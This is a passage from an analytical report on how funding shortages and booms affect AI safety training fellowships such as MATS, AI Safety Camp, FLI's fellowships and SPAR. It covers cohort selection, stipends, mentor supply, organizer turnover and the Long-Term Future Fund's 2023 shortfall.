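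FLI doesn't explain the decline, and its notice doesn't mention money. One possible reason is a pledge it asks fellows to make. They must confirm that they know FLI considers it "a net negative for humanity" to go from the fellowship to a company racing to build human-level or more capable AI without pushing for strong, binding regulation. This applies even to jobs on safety teams. A fellow who joins such a company within two years of finishing must give half their gross pay to charity, including half of any stock options. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

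The pledge may have led some good applicants to go elsewhere, though FLI hasn't published when it introduced the pledge or how many people applied each year. The pledge also suggests that FLI might be reassessing where its fellows end up working. MATS counts an alumnus on Anthropic's safety team as a success, but FLI would consider the same move harmful. If many fellows were taking such jobs, FLI could conclude that the fellowship wasn't doing what it wanted, however good their research was. This is a guess, since FLI has praised its fellows' work and hasn't linked the pause to the jobs they take afterward.

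FLI both funds and hosts its fellowships, so an outside donor can't keep them open if FLI itself doubts that they are worth running. AI Safety Camp, by contrast, could survive a refusal from one funder by persuading another.

FLI's pause and CAIF's new terms also affect the same students. Someone who wants to start a PhD in the fall of 2027 can't apply for FLI's five years of support and can get only a research budget from CAIF. In each of the previous two years, a student could have applied to both for a living stipend. The two organizations seem to have made their decisions separately.

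The number of places lost is small. The latest listed FLI technical class had two people, and CAIF probably paid living stipends to two or three in 2026, so together they supported about five new students a year, far fewer than a single MATS cohort. But FLI pays each PhD fellow for five years, and CAIF for three. Two FLI fellows therefore receive ten person-years of support, equivalent to about 43 places in the main MATS program, which lasts 12 weeks. The effect will also take longer to appear, because a student starting in 2027 with FLI's support would have finished in about 2032.

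### The Atlas Fellowship

Atlas was only partly an AI safety program. It brought high-school students to Berkeley for 11 days, with all expenses paid, to discuss AI, reasoning and global problems. In 2022 it ran five of these programs for 111 students from 18 countries. For 2023 it advertised a special focus on AI and offered up to 100 students $10,000 scholarships.

Atlas was well funded at first, with $5 million from Open Philanthropy and another $5 million from the FTX Future Fund by July 2022. The Future Fund's grant was almost five times the total of its four known AI safety training grants. If Atlas counts as AI safety training, the Future Fund mattered much more to such programs than those four grants suggest.

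The fund then collapsed, but Atlas kept going for another year. Open Philanthropy, which had made its first grant to Atlas in March 2022, later gave it $1.8 million for general support. Atlas's plans for 2023 included sessions in July and August, and two more in November and December if enough strong students applied.

That November its co-founder announced the closure instead. The Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023) gives three reasons:

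- He had hoped to expand to hundreds of students a year, but the funding landscape had changed and was "unlikely to support such scaling".
- The program had helped talented students take on ambitious projects, but less than he had hoped.
- He and other staff expected to do more good by working on AI safety, and planned to look for jobs there.

The first reason is that Atlas's founder wanted a much larger program and, when he could no longer expect to build it, preferred to stop. The letter doesn't say that Atlas had run out of money or couldn't have kept teaching 100 students a year. AI Safety Camp's unpaid organizers, by contrast, kept going that winter.

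The other two reasons might not have been enough in 2022. A program with disappointing results can hire new staff, change its curriculum and try again when money is plentiful, but the same results may not justify another year once funders raise their bar. A funding shortage can therefore close a program that still has some money. It's impossible to tell from the letter how much each reason mattered.

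The third reason also has little to do with a shortage. As AI advanced, the people running Atlas came to think that working directly on safety was more urgent than teaching teenagers. They could just as easily have left for that work during a boom in AI safety jobs.

### How many were funding failures?

None of the five programs is known to have closed because its money ran out. Atlas comes closest, since a change in funding ended its plans for growth, but its staff also had other work they wanted to do.

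FLI's three fellowships count as one case, because FLI both funded and hosted them and began to reconsider its approach. CAIF probably fits the same pattern, although the approaching end of its main donor's commitment may have mattered as much as its change of leadership. None of the five merged with another program or continued under a new name.

The five programs reflect only three decisions, because FLI made a single decision about three of them, so they shouldn't be counted as five independent pieces of evidence. Money was a factor in the 2023 decision and may have been one in CAIF's. CAIF and FLI both made their decisions in 2026, during the boom, but Coefficient's money didn't automatically reach either of them, and there's no sign that either asked for it.

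These cases probably make funding failures look rarer than they are. FLI and CAIF have staff and websites, and can publish a notice when they change a program. A program run by a few volunteers may fail to get a grant and stop without any announcement. If AI Safety Camp's organizers had taken other jobs in 2024 instead of appealing for money, they might never have published a letter explaining why the camp ended.

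## How do funding swings change who gets a place, and how good the cohort is?

Funding affects the number of places much more clearly than the quality of the cohort. Programs can't rank applicants precisely, so they can double a cohort without lowering its average quality much. Mentors at MATS gave four successive cohorts similar ratings. A funding shortage probably affects which good applicants get in more than how good the cohort is, because some applicants can't work for months without pay and others can't wait for a late offer.

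### When the budget sets the size of the cohort

MATS turns away people its mentors want. In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and mentors ranked 189 of them as candidates for a place, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. MATS made offers to 126 people, or 5.7 percent of applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list. It could have made 50 percent more offers, all to people a mentor had chosen. At Kidd's figure of $40,800 per additional fellow, those places would have cost about $2.6 million.

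Money may not have been the only obstacle, since a mentor can rank more people than they have time to supervise. Some of the 63 may also have got in after others declined. But mentors had wanted more fellows than MATS could take in an earlier cohort too. They asked for 223 in total, while MATS planned to accept 80 and set its quality cut-offs for mentors partly to fit that number.

A simple example, with invented numbers, gives an idea of what extra places do to quality. Suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 places and their ability follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The program scores everyone and admits the highest scorers. The average ability of those admitted, in standard deviations above the average applicant, is

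r × φ(z) ÷ p

Here p is the share admitted, z is the cut-off score in standard deviations, φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point, and r is the correlation between scores and real ability. With perfect scores, r is 1.

| Share admitted | Average ability, perfect scores | Average ability, r = 0.5 | Share of the best 1% who get in, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.06 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 | 52% |
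| 20% | 1.40 | 0.70 | 71% |

If new money doubles the cohort to 200, the cohort's average quality falls by 0.31 standard deviations if scores measure quality perfectly, and by about 0.15 if they are noisy. In the noisy case, the average fellow goes from being better than about 85 percent of applicants to about 81 percent. If the number of applications also doubles and their quality stays the same, the program still admits 5 percent and the average doesn't fall.

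A cohort's average quality may also be the wrong measure. After the summer 2023 cohort, a MATS staff member thought it plausible that the top one to five scholars accounted for most of the impact. In the noisy example, a cohort of 100 would include about seven of the 20 best applicants, and a cohort of 200 about ten. A funding cut that halved the cohort would therefore raise its average quality but lose about three of the 20 best applicants, and the program wouldn't know who they were.

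Some rejected applicants try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 percent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Others give up. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* describes conversations with a few people who left AI safety after MATS or a similar program rejected them.

### Is selection really that noisy?

MATS's own records suggest a correlation of roughly 0.5 between fellows' application data and the ratings their mentors later gave them. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the application data explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings in three cohorts, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51.

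These figures could be too high, because each comes from only 55 to 67 fellows and a model with several predictors tends to fit a small sample too well. They could also be too low, because MATS had ratings only for the people it admitted. Nearly all of them had strong applications, so MATS couldn't measure how well applications separate strong candidates from weak ones.

The same objection came up over *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive*, which concerns a student fellowship in effective altruism. The objection is weaker for that fellowship's spring cohorts, because the organizers admitted most applicants.

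Experienced researchers find newcomers hard to judge in person too. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* quotes an anonymous senior researcher who compared their first impressions of 60 junior people with their current views. The average rating had hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two people the researcher now rated highest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher reconstructed the first impressions from memory, so the real ones may have been even less accurate.

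### Applications and ratings at MATS

MATS has become more selective as it has grown. It had 461 applicants for summer 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* provides the later application figures, and MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* provides the ratings.

| Cohort | Applications | Fellows | Fellows per 100 applications | Average mentor rating, out of 10 | Rated 8 or higher |
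|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th, summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 13.0 | – | – |
| 6th, summer 2024 | 1,184 | 95 | 8.0 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7th, winter 2024–25 | 878 | 76 | 8.7 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8th, summer 2025 | 1,454 | 106 | 7.3 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9th, winter 2026 | 1,296 | 93 | 7.2 | 7.52 | 40% |
| 10th, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7 | – | – |

For the sixth to ninth cohorts, the number of fellows counts only those whom mentors rated. This is close to the cohort's size but doesn't always match it. For summer 2025, for example, MATS lists a different number, 98 fellows.

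Places roughly doubled between 2023 and 2026 while applications almost quintupled. This should have improved the cohorts if the extra applicants were as good as the earlier ones, but those applicants may have been weaker. When MATS began advertising more widely, it expected "some lowering of average applicant quality". The share of applicants with doctorates fell from 28 percent in winter 2026 to 8 percent that summer, but the summer figures leave out a quarter of applicants, so the real fall could be much smaller.

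The mentor ratings barely changed. The highest and lowest averages are 0.36 points apart, which could be chance with about 100 fellows in each cohort. But the ratings can't rule out an effect of cohort size, because MATS took between 7.2 and 8.7 fellows per 100 applications across the four rated cohorts. On the noisy assumptions above, that difference would change average ability by only about 0.04 standard deviations, which is too small to detect with ratings like these.

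The mentors' scores also don't separate fellows' different strengths well. Mentors scored each fellow on technical skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 69 percent of the variation. A mentor impressed by someone's experiments will tend to give them higher scores on everything else, so a cohort could know less about AI risk than the one before without its scores falling much. The mentors also change between cohorts, and they are rating people they chose themselves.

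These ratings don't cover the fifth cohort, which MATS selected in the winter of 2023–24 while it was short of money, but MATS did count that cohort's publications. Including people who stayed for an extension, about 65 percent of the fifth cohort's alumni in the data had published something, compared with 76 percent for the sixth cohort and 77 percent for the seventh, though the later cohorts had had less time to publish. This is consistent with the shortage having done harm, but the gap amounts to about six people. The shortage also only prevented MATS from adding some extra places, and it isn't obvious why that would have made the remaining fellows worse.

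### When the money comes late

Late funding can lower the quality of a cohort without making it larger. Suppose the program in the example plans to admit 100 of 2,000 applicants, but half of the people it wants have accepted other offers by the time it can confirm their places. It must go twice as far down its list, so the average quality of its fellows falls as if it had admitted 200. A rushed application period that halves the number of applicants has the same effect. The loss is larger if the people who leave are the ones every program wanted.

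During its funding shortage, MATS opened applications for winter 2023–24 on 20 October, closed most of them on 17 November, and expected scholars in Berkeley on 8 January. That left just over seven weeks to choose people and get them there. For winter 2027, MATS allowed 19 weeks between the deadline and the first day.

A short schedule is harder on applicants from some countries than others. Citizens of countries in the US visa waiver program could get permission to travel in three days, but MATS warned that everyone else might wait much longer for a visa. A strong applicant from India could therefore miss out on a place that an equally strong applicant from Germany could accept.

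It isn't clear that money caused the short schedule. MATS was a smaller organization then, with a simpler selection process, and might have recruited when it did anyway. Measuring the effect of late funding would require figures on how many people decline a program's offers and why, and none seem to have been published.

### Who can afford an unpaid place?

AI Safety Camp decided in advance whose stipends to cut. It offered $1,500 to each research lead and $1,000 to each team member, but only to people who said the money would help their work. For the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp planned to pay in this order, with the tenth edition's costs as a guide:

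1. Research leads, up to $36,000.
2. Team members in low-income countries, up to $28,000.
3. All other team members, up to $78,000.

AI Safety Camp didn't have the last $78,000 for its tenth edition, so as many as 78 people who would have liked a stipend went without. Putting project leads first and people in poor countries second makes sense, since a project probably can't survive the loss of its lead and, as the camp pointed out, a little money goes further in a poor country. But a person's country is only a rough guide to their savings, so this order puts someone in Lagos with rich parents ahead of someone in London with debts.

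Stipends are also the most expensive part of the camp, at 76 percent of a full budget. Linsefors largely shared John Salter's doubts about them. Commenting on Remmelt's appeal, she guessed that they brought not much more than 20 percent of the camp's value and called them its least cost-effective part. If both figures are right, a dollar spent on the rest of the camp does almost 13 times as much good as a dollar spent on stipends. But she thought stipends for people in low-income countries were probably worth the money.

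The case for stipends is that they help people commit. AI Safety Camp says they let young researchers concentrate on a project instead of taking side jobs, which also reduces the organizers' work. Chris Leong, who led a project, wrote that his stipend let him worry less about money and focus more on the work.

Going by the camp's price list, this effect seems small, at least on the number of projects. Stipends would have cost $46,000 for each extra project they allowed, compared with $3,000 for a third organizer. To be worth the cost, stipends would have to make all 40 projects noticeably better or bring in good people who couldn't otherwise join. Ellen's appeal for the twelfth edition doesn't include stipends at either funding level, so the camp seems to have accepted this for now.

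Losing a stipend matters much more in a full-time program. Participants in the camp can usually keep their jobs, and few people could live on its $1,000 stipend, which comes to about $333 a month. MATS fellows can't keep their jobs during the program, and in summer 2023 they received $4,800 a month. In a MATS alumni survey, 30 percent said they would have come without a stipend.

The other 70 percent might not have come. If only 30 percent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied, MATS would have had to offer places to 19 percent of them instead of 5.7 percent. In the noisy example, a change of about that size lowers the average by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, twice the drop from doubling the cohort from 5 to 10 percent of applicants. This estimate assumes that applicants are like alumni, and that people who can afford to work unpaid are as able as those who can't. It may understate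 the problem, since MATS was also providing housing.

Cutting stipends doesn't always reduce the number of applicants. The Cooperative AI PhD fellowship drew more applications in the round when it cut living stipends, and the share it accepted fell from 9 percent to just under 6 percent. Many PhD students already have funding from their universities, though, and applications from people without it could have fallen even as the total rose.

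A program would need to ask applicants about their finances to find out who drops out when stipends disappear. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers gender and race but not income or savings, so it can't answer that question. Women did better than men in two of the four cohorts and worse in the other two, which gives no sign of a consistent gap.

### When growth strains assessment

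A program that grows quickly has to read many more applications, often before it has hired more people to read them. Until 2026, groups of mentors at MATS reviewed their own applicants, with some central review in the ninth cohort. For summer 2026, MATS centralized the process and had a language model grade applications against criteria. This and a few special routes narrowed the 2,203 applicants to 804 before mentors chose among them.

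The resulting score is useful but far from precise. Among main research track applicants who reached the mentors, an applicant whom a mentor ranked had a higher score than one whom no mentor ranked 68 percent of the time, according to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* Chance alone would give 50 percent.

Some people did well after failing the screen. Neel Nanda runs his own selection and chooses candidates after they complete a period of training. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* identifies 14 of his trainees whom the central screen would have rejected. Mentors ranked eight of them, mostly through Nanda's process. Nanda had seen them do research, which an application form can't show. But training people before choosing them takes a mentor's time, so it is hard to do for thousands of applicants.

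Under pressure, a program may also rely too much on criteria that are easy to score. MATS (2026) found that scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got into three earlier cohorts but had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated the people admitted. It recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it.

AI Safety Camp handles growth differently, by having research leads interview and choose their own teams. Before leads took this over, according to the camp, reading team applications took more of the organizers' time than anything else. The tenth edition had 405 applications for 32 projects, or about 13 per project, which is manageable for a lead. The organizers still have to assess every project proposal, and they cut back on that work when they were unpaid.

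### Were the camp's lean years its weakest?

At AI Safety Camp, the cohort grew fastest in a year when there was no money to pay the organizers.

| Edition | Team applications | Participants | Participants per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th (2022) | 229 | – | – |
| 8th (2023) | 219 | 52 | 24 |
| 9th (2024) | 222 | 130–159 | 59–72 |
| 10th (2025) | 405 | About 160, at five per project | About 40 |

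Thomas Kwa gave the count of 52 in the discussion of AI Safety Camp's January 2024 appeal. The participant counts include research leads, who apply separately, so the true acceptance rates are somewhat lower. The camp called the 405 applications a 65 percent increase, which implies about 245 for the ninth edition. Its earlier figure of 222 was probably incomplete. Larkin repeats an estimate that part-time remote programs generally accept about 20 percent of applicants, and selective full-time ones 3 to 10 percent.

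Funding and cohort size moved in opposite directions at the camp, because an extra participant cost it almost nothing. The ninth edition had at least two and a half times as many people as the eighth, from about the same number of applications. Under the noisy assumptions, accepting 59 percent of applicants instead of 24 percent would lower average ability by about 0.3 standard deviations. Growth lowers average ability more in an open program than in a selective one, because the open program has fewer good applicants left to add.

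Ellen considered the third and fourth editions the camp's worst. Both ran on very little money, but his burnout and the pandemic make it hard to tell how much the money mattered. A larger budget might have prevented the burnout by paying for someone to share the work. Ellen was also judging the editions as a whole, including how well he had run them, and not just the participants.

The ninth edition is a useful comparison because its organizers were also short of money but did not face a pandemic. When it ended, Linsefors wrote in AI Safety Camp's announcement that "as usual, it was a success".

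## What happens to mentors and organizers when funding is uncertain?

When a training program runs short of money, its mentors usually keep their jobs and go back to their own research. Its organizers may have no other income, so a long shortage can force them out. A program can find mentors again for its next cohort, but it may not survive if everyone who knows how to run it leaves at once.

### Why money doesn't buy more mentors

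Newcomers need supervisors who already do good research, and most of these people have full-time jobs. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS lists mentors from OpenAI, Oxford University, Coefficient Giving and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Programs also share mentors. Gary Abel, a biosecurity mentor in that cohort, has worked with fellows at ERA and at SPAR, the part-time remote program.

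Mentoring seems to take few hours in total, but they have to come from senior researchers who can each spare only a few. MATS reports that in the winter 2023–24 cohort, the median scholar's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing about hiring in the field, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. At two hours a week for 12 weeks, they would need 48,000 to 60,000 hours of conversation with mentors, about a year's work for 24 to 30 people.

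In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that employers had the same problem. Even with enough money, a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops. This conclusion rests on interviewees' impressions rather than measurements, but it agrees with what mentors have reported. In winter 2023–24, 95 percent of MATS's mentors said an extra scholar would take time from their own projects, and 20 percent said it would take time from their other scholars.

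Higher pay probably wouldn't change this much. Few programs publish what they pay mentors, if they pay them at all. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* offers $100 for the first three hour-long calls and $300 for continuing through the semester. Survey answers from MATS mentors implied that they value their time at an average of $690 an hour, though this comes from at most about 15 people. At that rate, two hours a week for 12 weeks would cost more than $16,000 per fellow, close to the $19,200 stipend MATS now offers. The benefits these mentors reported most often were helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience and advancing AI safety.

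Programs also have to book mentors early. By August 2026, MATS was already taking mentor applications for its summer 2027 cohort, which starts on 1 June. SPAR needs less notice. *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* (agucova, 2024) gives a mentor deadline of 25 November for a round starting 11 weeks later, on 10 February.

### The mentors MATS couldn't use

Before its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS had money for about 50 scholars and 23 mentors. It said up to seven more mentors, from organizations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, were interested and could take another 10 to 15 scholars at $21,000 each. The expansion would have cost $210,000 to $315,000 in total.

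The cohort ended up with 63 scholars, but MATS names only 23 mentors. Some of the seven may have replaced people who dropped out. But the program had no more mentors than it had planned for, so a mentor group of the same size seems to have taken on the extra scholars.

Those 23 also had room for more scholars, and most got fewer than they had asked for. MATS's executive team assigned places where one more scholar would do the most good. An experienced mentor might get a fourth scholar before a less experienced one got a first, but a new mentor could also get a first scholar before an experienced mentor got an eighth.

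The shortage also wasted some of the mentors' time. MATS could afford coding tests for only 20 to 32 percent of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application to decide who should take one. One mentor spent time choosing applicants for coding interviews, then learned that MATS wanted to hold the interviews only when really necessary, and none took place.

It isn't known what the unused mentors did that winter. Of the mentors who took part, 74 percent said mentoring had taken time from projects they were already pursuing outside MATS, and some would otherwise have mentored for another program. Constellation was running one, Astra, at the same time. So the unused mentors' time wasn't necessarily lost to AI safety, and some of it probably went into research that was just as useful.

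But the field did lose a chance to produce more experienced mentors. One mentor estimated that the winter cohort had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months. They planned to take two or three interns that summer at CHAI, an AI safety center at Berkeley, and thought they might otherwise have felt confident taking only one or two.

### Did mentors run short when money returned?

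MATS has never lacked applicants to mentor since then. What it has sometimes lacked is enough time from the people it most wants.

| Cohort | Applied to mentor | Mentors | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th, winter 2023–24 | – | 23 | 63 | 2.7 |
| 7th, winter 2024–25 | 87 | 38 | 77 | 2.0 |
| 8th, summer 2025 | 115 | 57 | 98 | 1.7 |
| 10th, summer 2026 | – | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |

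MATS had 80 funded places to fill for winter 2024–25. Some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS offered them, so it offered the places to other mentors and brought in more mentors from its waiting list, but it still finished three scholars short. A year earlier, MATS couldn't afford all the scholars its mentors wanted. The shortfall was small, but it suggests that mentors' time had replaced funding as the limit.

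MATS had also turned away more than half of the people who applied to mentor. Twelve advisers rated the applicants, and MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, along with some rated between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research. It could have filled the last three places by accepting more of the others, but it lacked mentors it thought good enough. By winter 2026, it was accepting only 27 percent of mentor applicants.

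In the largest group of mentors in summer 2026, which MATS calls the "megastream", each project has a primary mentor, and others can join as co-mentors. Three researchers might therefore share three fellows, so the falling number of fellows per mentor doesn't mean that each fellow now gets twice as much supervision. Co-mentoring lets a busy person at an AI company help without taking full responsibility for anyone, but 100 mentors who share projects couldn't necessarily each supervise a fellow alone.

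Some mentors also matter much more than others. Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS scholars, more than a tenth of the just over 500 people MATS had supported by early 2026. If he stopped, MATS would need several typical mentors to replace him.

MATS moved to three cohorts a year in autumn 2026, which makes it more important that mentors return. At the summer ratio of mentors to fellows, three cohorts of 120 would need 300 mentor places a year, filled by new mentors or by people serving more than once.

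No program seems to have published a retention rate for mentors, let alone compared rates before and after a funding gap. The closest figure is from MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, in which seven of the 23 mentors had mentored in an earlier cohort. At most seven of the previous cohort's 15 mentors therefore came straight back. But MATS may not have invited all of them, and a growing program needs new mentors even if none leave. If all 57 mentors from summer 2025 had returned the next summer, MATS would still have needed 43 more. Someone could estimate retention by comparing the list of mentors from each cohort, but they would also need to know who had offered to return and been turned down.

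Other programs have found many more supervisors by asking for less experience. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, grew from more than 80 projects in fall 2025 to more than 130 in spring 2026. SPAR called the spring round the largest of any AI safety research fellowship. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. That could be because they lack mentors or because their admissions are strict.

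### Established mentors or research leads?

MATS responds to the shortage of senior researchers by trying to get as much as possible from each one, while AI Safety Camp tries to manage without them.

MATS expects most of its impact to come from a few exceptional scholars, and it regards time spent mentoring as time taken from valuable research. It would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant." Its research managers meet scholars every week, identify what is holding them up and report to the mentor. In winter 2023–24, the median mentor estimated that this gave them four extra productive hours over ten weeks and valued the service at $3,000.

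Four hours covers only two weeks of contact with one scholar, so research managers don't free enough time for a typical mentor to take on another person. The managers' main value may be giving scholars help that mentors wouldn't have provided. Fifty-seven percent of mentors said they would "probably not" have spent the extra time themselves.

Linsefors, defending AI Safety Camp in 2024, argued that MATS's approach can't grow enough to serve everyone worth training. After MATS has taken the best-known mentors, she wrote, dozens of other people could still mentor, and hundreds of newcomers would be worth mentoring. She also thought a research lead had an easier job than a mentor, because a lead plans and runs one project but doesn't have to guide anyone's general development as a researcher.

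The camp makes leads do part of the work themselves, and Linsefors believed this largely made up for their lack of experience. A lead who works the required ten hours a week and has four team members has two and a half hours per person, slightly more than the median MATS scholar got from a mentor, but those ten hours also include the lead's own research.

Applying to lead a research project at AI Safety Camp doesn't take much experience. For the 2026 edition, people could apply if they were at least a year into a PhD or had finished the camp itself or a program such as MATS, and other research experience could count too. Someone could therefore join a team one year and apply to lead one the next. The organizers judged each application on its project proposal, which the applicant first had a chance to improve. Leads of campaigns against harmful AI development needed experience overseeing similar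 work or a solid plan to recruit teammates who had it.

Thomas Kwa worried that AI Safety Camp might use mentors' time inefficiently. This objection has little force if the project leads are people MATS wouldn't choose anyway. Habryka's complaint that the leads had become too weak is more serious. Chris Leong, a supporter of the camp who got a lot out of leading a project, had a related concern. He wanted the camp to filter projects more strictly because he thought it was asking too much of newcomers to judge which research was worth doing. Linsefors replied that every project already needed a convincing explanation of how it would reduce the risks from AI.

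Lucius Bushnaq thought the camp had done well without famous mentors in the past, and he remembered only the 2022 edition having many of them. He also looked briefly at the ninth edition's projects and was surprised that they seemed no worse on average than those from his own edition. Nobody has compared similar newcomers supervised by famous mentors and by research leads, so it is unclear how much newcomers lose by working with a research lead.

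SPAR falls between the two. It typically looks for mentors with the experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS scholar and asks for two to ten hours a week. A MATS fellow could therefore supervise someone at SPAR soon after finishing. A few move up even faster. *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud* describes how Cloud went from being a fellow in MATS's sixth cohort to co-mentoring in a single round. Cutting fellowship places can therefore reduce the supply of mentors a year or two later, although most fellows don't become mentors that quickly.

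The camp's model is less vulnerable to uncertain funding. When the camp invited proposals for its 2026 edition, it had no money for stipends and expected that even a late grant would pay only people in low-income countries. A lead in London would work at least 130 hours over three months without pay. The camp still ran 27 projects, but only because someone was there to organize them.

### When organizers leave

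AI Safety Camp warned in January 2024 that "it's hard to start a program again once organisers move on." Linsefors and Ellen were running the ninth edition unpaid at the time. A year later the organizers argued that restarting the camp would cost more than keeping it going, because their successors would have to build it up from scratch. They gave no figures, and both times they were asking for money to pay themselves.

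The organizers' work looks hard to hand over to someone new. For the 2026 edition, the camp guaranteed research leads who applied on time at least one call with its staff. The organizer whose ideas were closest to the lead's then helped improve the plan, with comments from former leads and a few other trusted people. A successor could copy the application form and calendar in an afternoon, but would need much longer to get to know the former leads and learn which proposals tend to work.

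Organizers who leave are also hard to replace. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that almost no one outside the AI safety community has experience building this kind of program. Students who run university AI safety groups are obvious candidates, but most want to become researchers, partly because technical jobs usually pay better. The review was written by someone who learned the work during six months at Astra, so good training for organizers can itself depend on fellowship funding.

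A program can survive losing one organizer. When Linsefors stepped back from organizing in 2025, she remained an adviser, and Ellen and Kralisch ran the next edition. In early 2024, the camp had risked losing both organizers at once. Its alumni have also helped run it, as JJ Hepburn did for the fourth edition.

Kairos, then a new organization, took over SPAR from the spring 2025 round, according to agucova. The announcement gives no reason for the change, so it may have had nothing to do with money. SPAR kept its format of three-month remote projects and reached its record size a year later. This suggests that a program can survive a change of organizer if an organization with its own staff is ready to take it on.

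Astra may be an example of a successful restart. Kidd reported in 2025 that former MATS staff went on to "(re)found" it, which suggests that it had lapsed after running in the winter of 2023–24. If so, AI Safety Camp's warning doesn't apply to every program. But Constellation already had an office and a community of researchers, and the people who rebuilt Astra had worked at MATS. The camp has no parent organization that could keep its contacts and records while it looked for new organizers.

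Other former MATS staff now manage Anthropic's outside partnerships on AI safety or help other safety organizations grow. Kidd didn't say how many people had left or why. He presented their new jobs as one of MATS's achievements, and they may well be good for the field. MATS had to replace experienced staff, but it was growing and could afford to.

Atlas, the program for high-school students that closed in 2023, permanently lost its organizers. One of its co-founders now works at METR and is among MATS's autumn 2026 mentors, but no one took over Atlas's summer program.

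## Do funding gaps push newly trained people out of the field?

Funding gaps probably push some people out of AI safety, but nobody has counted them. The best-documented gap came in 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) ran short of money just as many MATS participants were asking it to fund their next months of research. Economists have tracked people through similar gaps in American biomedical science. Some lost their jobs when funding was delayed by little more than a month, and many of those seem to have left the country for good. AI safety fellows can find well-paid work more easily, so a gap is less likely to leave them unemployed and more likely to send them to another job, which may or may not involve safety.

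### The shortage of 2023

A fellow's stipend stops when the program ends. Under the older terms in MATS's *Program Overview*, selected scholars could continue for another four months if their mentors approved and the LTFF funded them. The LTFF had also given MATS $316,000 when the program was new, so it had helped create the demand for this extension funding.

Applications to the fund rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. After FTX collapsed, the fund raised its funding bar. By its own ratings, 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 would have failed the new bar. Even so, it was spending about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, and on 3 July it had $993,000 left. It then put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that were above the new bar.

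Of every 100 projects that the fund would have supported in early 2022, about 72 would have passed the new bar, and about 43 of those 72 would also have avoided the hold, assuming that the later applications were of similar quality.

Open Philanthropy had supplied 40 percent of the LTFF's money in 2022, but both organizations wanted the fund to be more independent. At the same time, Open Philanthropy therefore replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match, giving $2 for every $1 from other donors.

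On 29 August 2023, Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who helped run the LTFF and its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, asked the public for money in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023). Their appeal quoted Oliver Habryka, who thought the LTFF's next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. One reason was that many MATS participants were applying to continue their research, and their applications were urgent and unusually good. Another manager, Lawrence Chan, wanted to fund a third to a half of the AI safety projects in a batch he had reviewed, but the LTFF was on course to fund far fewer.

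Both men were helping to raise money, so they had a reason to stress how good the applications were. But Habryka also admitted he had reservations about the fund and wasn't sure it could make good use of more than about $2 million.

### How large was the shortfall?

Linch and calebp worked out what the LTFF needed for the next six months.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Grants, at $1 million a month | 6.0 |
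| Share of running costs | 0.2 |
| **Total wanted** | **6.2** |
| Donations expected without an appeal | 0.7 |
| Open Philanthropy's match on those donations | 1.4 |
| **Total expected** | **2.1** |
| **Shortfall** | **4.1** |

Open Philanthropy's match reduced how much other donors had to give to fill the LTFF's shortfall, but it was capped at $3.5 million. Of that, $1.4 million would match donations the fund already expected, and the remaining $2.1 million would match the next $1.05 million from the public. Donors would have to give the last $950,000 or so without a match. In total, they had to give about $2 million on top of what the fund already expected, nearly three times the expected amount.

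The match also made the fund's income less steady, because below the cap, the LTFF lost three dollars for every dollar a donor decided not to give.

Parikh guessed that $100 in August was as useful to the fund as $140 would be three months later. A reader, Tyler Maule, found this hard to believe. Many of the grants were salaries or stipends for 6 to 12 months, so he suggested paying half at once and the rest after larger donors had arrived. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, replied that more money would let the fund support more people, rather than give the same people more. He also thought promising to pay applicants later would cause many problems, though he didn't name them.

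If the LTFF had paid everyone half, it could have started about twice as many people on their projects, but twice as many would also have run out of funding partway through if the donations never came. Still, three months' pay gives a fellow time to look for a job or another funder, while a fellow on hold gets nothing. Maule's plan might have kept more people in the field for those months, as long as the fund was honest about the risk.

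### A quick recovery and slow replies

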